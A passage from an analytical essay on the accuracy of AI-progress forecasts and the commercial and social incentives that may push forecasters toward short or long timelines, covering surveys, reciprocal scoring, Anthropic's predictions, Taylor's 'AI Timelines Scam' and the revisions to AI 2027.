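A later survey tested people who tended to expect rapid AI progress. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked for forecasts of AI progress over the year and received 421 responses, mostly from people it had reached through social media and its newsletter. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If these respondents were prone to exaggerate, their forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

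Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, so forecasters mostly weren't too conservative. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecast was 62% and the best score was 82%. The one overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, where the forecast was 88% and the best score was 80.9%.

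The forecasters were furthest off on revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $30.4 billion. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

These forecasters had an easier task than those in the 2022 tournament, because they looked only one year ahead and could see how fast scores had been rising. Their accuracy is also little help in predicting whether AI will replace human workers by 2030. Respondents who expected that to happen by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so Epoch AI could not use the results to judge whose timelines were better. But the survey is evidence against the idea that people with short timelines routinely inflate forecasts that others can soon check.

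### Paying for answers due in 2100

Short-run questions are useful because organisers can pay for correct answers while forecasters still care about the money. To someone who discounts future money by 5% a year, a $100 prize due in 2100 was worth only about $2 in 2022. Even with a fair scoring rule, she might care more about what her friends thought of her forecast than about the prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to long-run questions because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

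In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed paying forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts rather than the outcome. Organisers split people with good records into separate groups and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. The 2022 tournament used this method to reward forecasts on its long-run questions.

Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on. But they could also converge on a less accurate one.

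Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if their answers match. If all three give the same number, whichever it is, none of them can gain by changing her answer. 500 million becomes the only stable answer if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the modelling and believes that everyone who does it will reach the same result.

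For transformative AI, the second condition is a problem because people who have spent years on the question disagree. A forecaster who has studied it carefully can't assume that other careful people will agree with her.

The proposal had some success in an experiment. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to predict quantities such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather about four weeks ahead. The researchers promised some of them prizes for low Brier scores and others prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that its prizes depended on chance. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's. When the researchers judged the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for low Brier scores.

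However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what happened, so participants who tried to match them were predicting the answers of people with a reason to be right. In a tournament about 2100, each group would be predicting the other's answers. The experiment also used familiar quantities with plenty of recent data, so the general expectation was unlikely to be far wrong.

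### Whether reciprocal scoring rewards consensus

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reward forecasters for ignoring information only they have. For example, a forecaster who has read an important article in a little-known language should leave it out of her forecast if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. As a remedy, they propose large teams that share information freely. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that none of them does is 0.5%.

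This works for hidden facts but not for unpopular judgements. An economist who expects explosive growth usually has no information that her colleagues lack. They have seen the same arguments and don't believe them, so a larger team of such colleagues would not make her forecast rewarding.

Karger and colleagues have a model in which forecasters report their honest estimates, but it assumes that forecasters initially consider every possible answer equally likely. In reality, forecasters often share a firm expectation. In the earlier growth example, everyone expects 2% growth, one forecaster's own study points to 10%, and her honest forecast is 6%. Suppose she and the others care equally about being right and about matching the average forecast.

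She expects the others' studies to point to about 6% on average, since that is her best estimate of growth. But the other forecasters will also move their forecasts toward 2%, so she expects those forecasts to average about 3.3%. She does best by publishing the midpoint between 3.3% and 6%, which is about 4.7%. If all the forecasters care only about matching each other, she should ignore her own study and publish the number everyone expects the others to choose, and 2% is the obvious candidate. So reciprocal scoring can reward consensus even if no forecaster cares about reputation.

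The results from 2022 suggest that this effect was not the main reason for superforecasters' low AI forecasts. Hadshar reports that the spread of their forecasts for when "advanced AI" would arrive fell by 38% during the tournament. But among the AI specialists, who had the same kind of reward, the spread grew by 35%. Only nine specialists answered that question, so their disagreement is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with a strong reward for consensus.

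If reciprocal scoring had been holding superforecasters' estimates down, the estimates should have risen in an unpaid survey after the tournament, when it no longer applied. Their median on a question about explosive economic growth was about 3% in both. In the tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed. In the survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could fully and cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy just as much.

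The two AGI questions set different standards, and people who have settled on a number after months of debate may repeat it. Hadshar also points to signs that forecasters answered inconsistently. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years. Differences in wording may have affected the forecasts more than the rewards did.

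### Prizes and leaderboards

Tournament prizes can also make forecasts more extreme. Contest theory predicts that paying only the top few rewards people for being right when others are wrong. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact odds on five questions and competed against 30 others. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she was honest and 17.3% if she misstated her uncertainty on two questions. Distorting a forecast on one question helped much less when the contest had about ten questions.

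The title of superforecaster is also a prize of this kind. Sempere and Lawsen report that the company Good Judgment draws new superforecasters from the top 2% of forecasters on its public website, and that the title brings prestige and career opportunities. Trying to finish in the top 2% is different from trying to be as accurate as possible, although the requirement to make more than 100 forecasts limits how much someone can gain by gambling.

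Some platforms had a flaw that favoured predictions of early change. In 2021, Good Judgment Open and similar sites averaged a forecaster's score over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and the answer is no. The forecasts from those two weeks decide the whole score if the event happens, but count for only two weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74% at first.

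Questions such as "Will AI do this by 2030?" can also resolve yes at any time but no only at the deadline. A forecaster on another platform admitted to considering this timing when he forecast a question on antitrust lawsuits against large technology companies. He would get many points if the answer was yes, and he did not expect to care about his forecasts by the time the question could resolve no.

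Other rules encouraged conformity. On Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, people could climb the overall rankings by answering as many questions as possible. One of the paper's two authors, a top-50 forecaster there, thought someone could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community's median forecast every time. At least one of the top ten forecasters had been less accurate than that median.

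Rules that reward a low average Brier score encourage people to avoid hard questions. A forecaster whose average is 0.09 should expect it to get worse if she answers any question with a true chance between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that chance exactly. If she thinks transformative AI by 2050 is a coin flip, she protects her average by skipping the question. Her absence could lower or raise the group's forecast, depending on who else answers.

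Platform rewards can therefore push forecasters toward the consensus, away from it, or toward predicting early change. That is a good reason to read a tournament's rules before trusting its forecasts, but the rewards don't give forecasters in general a reason to underestimate AI.

### Whether forecasters have adjusted

Superforecasters were slow to correct their early underestimates of AI progress. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, superforecasters by the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still predicted too little progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd did best.

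*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a series of monthly surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute runs with experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The second survey included 58 superforecasters and 277 experts, 60 of whom were economists (*Wave 2*, 2025).

LEAP asked participants in its first survey, in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, to rate how important AI would be by 2040. They used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times.

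| Group | Expected level, 2025 | Expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed half of the gap between them. Their most common choice for the likeliest level was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

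On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster change than experts do. Their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

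Sincere learning would explain these changes well, because AI had improved quickly and people selected for accuracy should respond to that. Herding could also explain some of them, because the general view of AI had shifted too. But superforecasters who were only following the experts would have had no reason to go past the experts' forecasts.

Their AGI forecasts are harder to interpret. Superforecasters gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. In 2022, superforecasters had given 2060 for "advanced AI", which was defined less strictly in some respects. But LEAP asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so someone who expected other panelists to be slow to recognise it should have given a later date than the one when she thought AGI would arrive.

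Questions that ask panelists to predict the panel's own answers are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an error about one such question after releasing *Introducing LEAP*.

Experts and superforecasters may both still be underestimating AI progress. In its April and May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked them to predict the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

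Superforecasters have also made forecasts that went against their commercial interest. In February 2026, LEAP published forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems and human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters gave the earliest median date, 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. People who sell forecasts have little to gain by predicting that machines will soon make better ones. However, some superforecasters added that the test favours AI and that losing on it wouldn't mean much, which would make the prediction less damaging to their business.

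The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These questions often require judgement about unusual events. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison dated from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the autumn.

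## Incentives toward short timelines in AI companies and safety circles

People who expected rapid progress did not inflate the forecasts they gave AI Digest for 2025, but nobody's salary or grant depended on that survey. The heads of AI companies need to persuade investors, and people who work on AI risk depend on funders and colleagues, many of whom think human-level AI is close.

The alleged incentive to predict short timelines is commercial in AI companies and mainly social in safety circles, where the allegation covers people with no financial interest in AI. The two allegations therefore need different evidence.

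### The commercial charge

The AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of large AI companies, argued in 2025 that the companies put imminent AGI at the centre of their pitch to investors. In its view, the promise of AGI has a "market-preserving function" because it keeps money flowing into the computing power that the largest models need. It says the promise also gives governments a reason to help American companies stay ahead of China and an excuse to leave today's AI unregulated. The institute thinks warnings about human extinction also help the companies by making flawed products sound all-powerful.

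Most of this is evidence of a motive to predict short timelines. The institute cites a start-up that investors valued at $30 billion within about a year of its founder leaving OpenAI, but it doesn't show that he or other founders disbelieve their own claims about AGI. It also writes that companies constantly say AGI is months or weeks away, although the executives' forecasts in its footnotes range from two to ten years.

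The ten-year figure comes from the head of Google DeepMind, who said in March 2025 that AI would match humans at any task in five to ten years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was predicting something similar within about two years. Both men gain from excitement about AI but gave different dates, so that motive alone doesn't determine the date. But Google can pay for its research out of advertising revenue, while Anthropic had to raise money from outside investors, so the difference is also what we would expect if commercial incentives shorten predictions.

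### Anthropic's predictions

Ryan Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, November 2025) says that Anthropic was the only AI company he knew of with an official AGI timeline. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had defined this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies.

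| Prediction | Made in | Expected date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Missed, in Greenblatt's judgement |
| AI may write essentially all code | March 2025 | About March 2026 | Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI wrote "most" code at major AI companies |
| Powerful AI | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet settled |
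| Powerful AI is likely if scaling laws hold | June 2026 | One or two more years | Not yet settled |

The last prediction, from Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), implies a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, at least several months later than the official forecast. "Scaling laws" there refers to the observed pattern that AI improves as developers use more computing power.

The predictions about code were too early, but AI companies later came close to fulfilling them. The predictions also sounded more dramatic than they were. Greenblatt points out that AI probably wrote most of Anthropic's finished code by late 2025, yet staff said it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

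Missing these dates doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. That fits the claim that false alarms do an AI company little harm. But Anthropic's business also brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, so investors had reasons to buy that didn't depend on a prediction about Nobel laureates.

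Greenblatt's own forecast gives a rough idea of how much the commercial motive could explain. He works at a nonprofit, and he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic predicted that date without stating a probability, and he guessed that it meant about 50%. He still thought transformatively powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years. So even if Anthropic chose its date purely for commercial reasons, removing that motive might push the forecast back by several years, but it wouldn't produce the forecast of an economist who expects growth to stay near its recent trend.

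### Optimism on Wall Street

The best evidence that employers reward optimism comes from stock analysts. Hong and Kubik followed about 12,000 of them at some 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000, ranked the houses by prestige, and examined which analysts moved to more or less prestigious ones.

| Analysts | Effect on their careers |
|---|---|
| Extremely accurate | 52% more likely to move up |
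| Extremely inaccurate | 62% more likely to move down |
| Mostly more optimistic than the consensus, at equal accuracy | 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down |

Hong and Kubik think brokerage houses valued optimists because they helped sell shares and win investment-banking business. Two further results support this. When an analyst's employer was underwriting the shares she covered, her accuracy mattered less and her optimism mattered more. Accuracy also mattered less during the 1996 to 2000 stock market boom, though the evidence that optimism mattered more was somewhat weaker.

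Merrill Lynch hired the analyst Henry Blodget after a more sceptical analyst left. Blodget was happy to accept the projections of internet companies' managers. After the shares he had championed collapsed, Merrill Lynch gave him Microsoft to cover, a coveted assignment.

This is stronger evidence of a one-sided reward than anything in the dispute over economists. It shows that some employers promote people for leaning one way even when they are no more accurate. It doesn't prove that analysts skewed their forecasts to win promotion, since the people promoted may already have been optimistic.

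An AI company makes predictions about a product it sells, much like a brokerage house whose analysts cover shares it is underwriting. To show that AI companies also reward optimistic forecasts, someone would have to track employees' forecasts and careers and find that those who predicted faster progress got better jobs or more shares than equally accurate colleagues. Without such a study, the comparison with brokerage analysts is only an analogy, though a good one during an investment boom.

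### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's October S-1 filing is a partial test of the claim that short timelines and talk of extinction both help to sell AI. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages concern risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the listed risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and damage to Amodei's reputation.

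These warnings are poor evidence of hype because the law requires companies to disclose what could hurt their investors. Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long worried about AI risk, thinks the filing played down the danger. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and was written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. But it presented AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan and said the company would lose to its rivals without it.

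If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic emphasised rapid progress to investors and de-emphasised catastrophe. That would support the AI Now Institute's view of near dates and count against its view of extinction warnings. Amodei has been much more alarming elsewhere. Ortutay reports that in September 2026, a month before the filing, he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct many agents to take over the whole internet.

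Investors do not seem to punish every sign of caution. On November 30, Anthropic put off its next model until January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", moved more than 100 staff to safety work and asked Congress for rules on AI. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have concluded, as the AI Now Institute would expect, that a model worth delaying must be very powerful. A single rise in the share price is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

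The political gains are also disputed. Amodei complains that he struggled for years to persuade policymakers that AI needed more than a hands-off approach. He treats this as a failure to communicate how fast AI was moving, but the AI Now Institute would count a hands-off government as a benefit to his company.

### Taylor's "AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, extended the charge beyond companies in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that social and political pressures systematically push estimates toward short timelines, and that people were "being duped into believing a lie".

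Taylor's first point was that short timelines attract funding. To justify a large grant, a project's leader has to claim that it will achieve something large, and AI projects look more valuable if advanced AI is possible soon. Taylor's example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the project won €1.3 billion from the European Union. By 2013, many people already considered it a failure. The example shows that funders sometimes reward ambitious deadlines. But Taylor picked a project that she knew had failed and didn't compare it with projects that promised less.

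Taylor also argued that fear of falling behind spreads short timelines. She compared this with the "missile gap", a false claim that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, which helped the US Air Force justify building more. Japan began its Fifth Generation AI project in 1982 and spent about $400 million on it without success. According to the AI Now Institute, the American counterpart, the Strategic Computing Initiative, spent $1 billion, partly out of anxiety about Japan, and also failed. Taylor heard the same reasoning in conversations about AI risk. People said someone careless would soon build AGI, so careful people had to build it first and discuss their strategy in private.

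This could explain how short timelines spread among people who earn nothing from them. But the causation could run the other way, since people who sincerely expect AGI soon have good reason to worry about who builds it.

Her third was that the field treats its critics badly. AI researchers shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he argued in 1965 that the methods of the time could not produce general intelligence. In 2018, researchers scolded the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for criticising deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, without offering an alternative. Taylor objected that if critics must offer an alternative, they can criticise one story about how AGI will soon arrive only by supplying another.

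### Replies to Taylor

Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers Taylor quoted, replied that she had left out important context. He agreed with Marcus about the limits of deep learning and was more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus. Yann LeCun, another of Marcus's critics, repeatedly told the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off. So at least two of the people who were rude to Marcus were not defending short timelines. Taylor corrected the essay and replied that the rule favours short timelines whatever the people who enforce it believe.

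Scott Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said most people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits. His main objection was that Taylor had looked for biases in only one direction. He thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about biases toward long timelines, in which case her essay was no reason for anyone to change their mind. He also objected to calling sincere but biased reasoning a scam. He suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable stating.

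Taylor answered that she could not honestly have written an equally convincing essay about the opposite bias, and that a prosecutor doesn't have to argue the defence's case. That is a fair reason to cover only one bias, but her conclusion that timelines were too short overall depends on the net effect of pressures in both directions.

Others described the opposite bias. One wrote that in 2019 long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who saw them as more scientifically respectable. Researchers who had lived through "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, were especially afraid of hype. Another reply was that nonprofits and universities aren't neutral either, because a think tank that sells advice benefits if a new technology seems dangerous.

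Taylor admitted that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for short timelines convincing. Since then, AI has advanced much faster than she and many other sceptics expected. Six years later, one participant in the debate wrote that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects and that its boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. The pressures Taylor described may still have been real, but they were a bad guide to how fast AI would improve.

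### Money, jobs and friends

Taylor's examples of mistreated critics come from AI research, so they are weak evidence about people who work on AI risk. The clearest evidence that those people are rewarded for short timelines is the attention a near date can attract. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which AI surpasses humans during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and Alexander is the blogger who had answered Taylor. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, almost a million people had visited the story's website within weeks, and team members had spoken at Harvard and OpenAI.

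The writing and the frightening ending could have drawn readers as well as the date. But the authors knew that the title mattered and surveyed themselves about it, and Kokotajlo's first two choices both contained "2027". Yudkowsky later said that the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained beforehand, and that in hindsight his own third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. A supporter defended the published title, arguing that other names would have attracted less attention.

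Funding seems to have created a different incentive. For years, Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of work on AI risk. In an influential 2020 forecast, one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. If grant-seekers had shaded their forecasts to please this funder, they would have moved toward 2050, not 2027.

Yudkowsky considered Cotra's premises plainly false and told her that her timelines were too long. He has since been scathing about people who believed the 2050 estimate. One critic replied that he was judging errors in only one direction. Yudkowsky had made a bet that implied disaster by 2030, and had suggested that small children might not live to reach kindergarten. The critic argued that if AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037, Cotra's stated forecast will have been more accurate than Yudkowsky's implied one.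 Progress since 2020 does make 2050 look late, which would mean that the leading funder in a community critics call alarmist was too conservative.

Hiring doesn't seem to require a short timeline either. Erdil and Barnett compared their views in 2025, when both worked at the research group Epoch AI. Barnett's median estimate for when growth would exceed 5% a year for a few years running was 10 to 15 years away, and Erdil's was about 35. Erdil had also debated Cotra and Kokotajlo in 2023. By his account, his timelines were about three times as long as Cotra's and ten times as long as Kokotajlo's. He remained part of the discussion, although he later decided that some of his forecasts had been too conservative. AI had approached gold-medal standard in the Mathematical Olympiad in about half the time he expected, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he predicted.

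The best evidence of social influence comes from Eli Lifland, another co-author of AI 2027, who lists his past forecasts and his reasons for changing them in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In mid-2024, he moved his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035. He had partly forgotten why, but thought it was at least in part because he had been "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

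That three-year change is small compared with the rest of his record. Between 2021 and early 2024, his median had moved from 2060 to 2038, and the reasons he gives are mostly about AI progress. At first he assumed that people in AI and AI safety were biased toward short timelines or selected for having them, so he discounted their views. His 2060 estimate was close to that of Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, so deference to a prominent figure may have kept his timeline long at first. Friends may later have influenced him to shorten it, though he may also have learned something from them, since an informed person's opinion is evidence.

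People who work on AI risk also have a good reason to talk about near dates more than the odds alone would justify. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives in 10 years and an 80% chance that it arrives in 40, and the same number of people work on safety each year. If the benefit of extra work is inversely proportional to the total work done by the deadline, an extra year of work now is worth 0.2/10 in the near case and 0.8/40 in the distant one. These values are equal, so it would make sense to give both cases equal attention even though the distant one is four times as likely. An outsider who hears people assume AGI within 10 years in half of their conversations could easily conclude that everyone expects it.

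The claim about social pressure would meet the standard set for critics of economists only if someone showed that people lose grants, jobs or respect because their timelines are long. Erdil's career is one counterexample. Lifland's record is better evidence than critics of economists usually have that the people around a forecaster can change his stated forecast, but he believed the new number, so it isn't evidence of misreporting. A three-year shift is also much too small to explain a gap of decades.

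### Reasons to keep a short timeline quiet

For a long time, predicting that human-level AI would arrive soon was likely to make someone look foolish outside AI circles. Toner recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. A reader who replied to her in 2025 said attitudes had changed only in the technology world. Two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them.

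Some people in AI companies also felt pressure toward conservative predictions. In March 2025, the month of Anthropic's official forecast, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 405* that he wanted to be more forthright about his belief that powerful AI would probably arrive before the end of that presidential term. If AI companies predicted short timelines for commercial gain, one would expect him to state this belief at every opportunity.

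He was mainly worried about acting on the belief. He had previously recommended policies that would be useful whenever powerful AI arrived, such as testing AI systems and monitoring their effects on the economy. If powerful AI was only two years away, governments might need to make testing compulsory, and AI companies might need security so strict that it would make their employees miserable. Those policies would be serious mistakes if he was wrong. He also feared that if he publicised specific dangers and they didn't materialise, people would see him as an alarmist and ignore later warnings.

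The executive describes the same fear of false alarms that critics attribute to economists, even though his employer would supposedly profit from such alarms. This is his own account, and an executive has reason to present himself as reluctant. But he published the belief anyway, so whatever pressure he felt didn't keep him quiet for long.

Anthropic's leaders have also tried to distance themselves from alarmists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent when concern about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. He thought a backlash was inevitable. In his account, sensational claims drew attention at first and damaged credibility later. This account also suits a company that wants to sound more responsible than its critics.

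Others keep quiet because explaining why they think AGI is close might help someone build it. For example, a researcher might believe that two existing techniques would work well together. One of Taylor's critics raised this point in 2019. Such silence would leave the published case for short timelines weaker than the private one, though outsiders can't check secret reasons and shouldn't give them much weight.

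### How the authors of "AI 2027" changed their forecasts

If lengthening a timeline seriously harmed people's careers or reputations in safety circles, few of them should do it publicly. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have done so several times. These are the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, according to the AI Futures Project's records.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
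|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The largest drop in Kokotajlo's median timeline came in 2020, two years before he joined OpenAI, so working for an AI company can't have caused it. His median fell by another two years around the time he joined, perhaps because he picked up his colleagues' optimism or saw research that outsiders couldn't.

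When the scenario appeared, both men's medians were later than 2027. They explain that 2027 was the single most likely year. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% during 2027, 17% during 2028 and 48% later. Her most likely year is 2027 and her median is 2028, yet she thinks there is a 65% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027.

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved to 2028 while he and his coauthors were still writing *AI 2027*. They considered setting the story a year later, but decided that this would take too much time and wouldn't change its implications. They disclosed the difference in a footnote and added a more prominent note in November 2025. Nobody misreported a belief, but the title led many readers to think the group's forecast was bolder than it was.

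That impression hurt them when they revised their dates. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they had moved the automation of coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project complained that similar articles elsewhere had compared the old most likely year with the new model's central estimate, and had attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. Their AGI medians had actually changed by about three or four years since April 2025. Supporters had warned that the press would treat any revision as a retreat. Renaming the scenario would have helped, but one of its authors thought the drawbacks were too great.

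The consequences were mostly embarrassment and time spent correcting journalists, and the group went on publishing scenarios and forecasts. When a pseudonymous blogger found mistakes in the model behind the scenario, the group corrected most of them and paid him $500, though it rejected his main conclusions. Lifland then pushed his median back by two years, partly because of corrections to the model. These responses are hard to reconcile with Taylor's picture of a field that punishes its critics.

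The AI 2027 scenario's early predictions were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. Although superforecasters had badly underestimated AI's benchmark scores, people who expected rapid progress could still predict dates that were too early.

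The forecasts then moved back toward shorter timelines. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI had been improving at programming faster than expected. In their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly more and admitted that their original method had "huge weaknesses".

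The largest change came in November 2026. METR had estimated that the rate of AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical level, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution about five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of so large an effect by then at less than 4%. All of them now expect that AI will be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

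Greenblatt's scepticism also looks less justified. He had expected AI to make research engineers about twice as fast by early 2027, and doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger gain. Anthropic's date for powerful AI may still prove too early, but only by about a year if the new forecasts are right.

The authors' changes to their timelines look more like attempts to follow the evidence. They would have had little reason to lengthen their timelines during 2025 if they were only trying to please a community with short ones, and they would not have reversed course ten months after the newspapers mocked them if they cared mainly about looking consistent. However, they now call for a pause in AI development, and an imminent date makes the case for one more urgent.

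A commercial motive could also affect their forecasts indirectly, through the data they use. Several methods in the November update extend trends in figures that Anthropic published about itself, including how much of its research AI has automated and how much faster its staff say AI makes them. Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too bullish. If Anthropic's employees overrate their own product, or the company chose flattering figures while it was selling shares, outside forecasters will have predicted faster progress without any incentive of their own to do so.

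## Survey answers from groups with opposite incentives

People who publish forecasts know that colleagues, investors or journalists will read them. Asking economists and people who work on AI the same questions in private is one way to find out whether this changes their forecasts. Karger and colleagues came close to this in their survey of AI's effects on the American economy, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

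If both charges are right, the economists had a reason to forecast slow growth and the AI professionals to forecast fast growth. But only 27 of the 52 AI professionals were research or engineering staff at AI companies, which weakens the contrast. The other 25 studied AI policy, mostly at think tanks.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030 so that they could separate opinions about AI from opinions about the economy.

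| Scenario | Programming | Research | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
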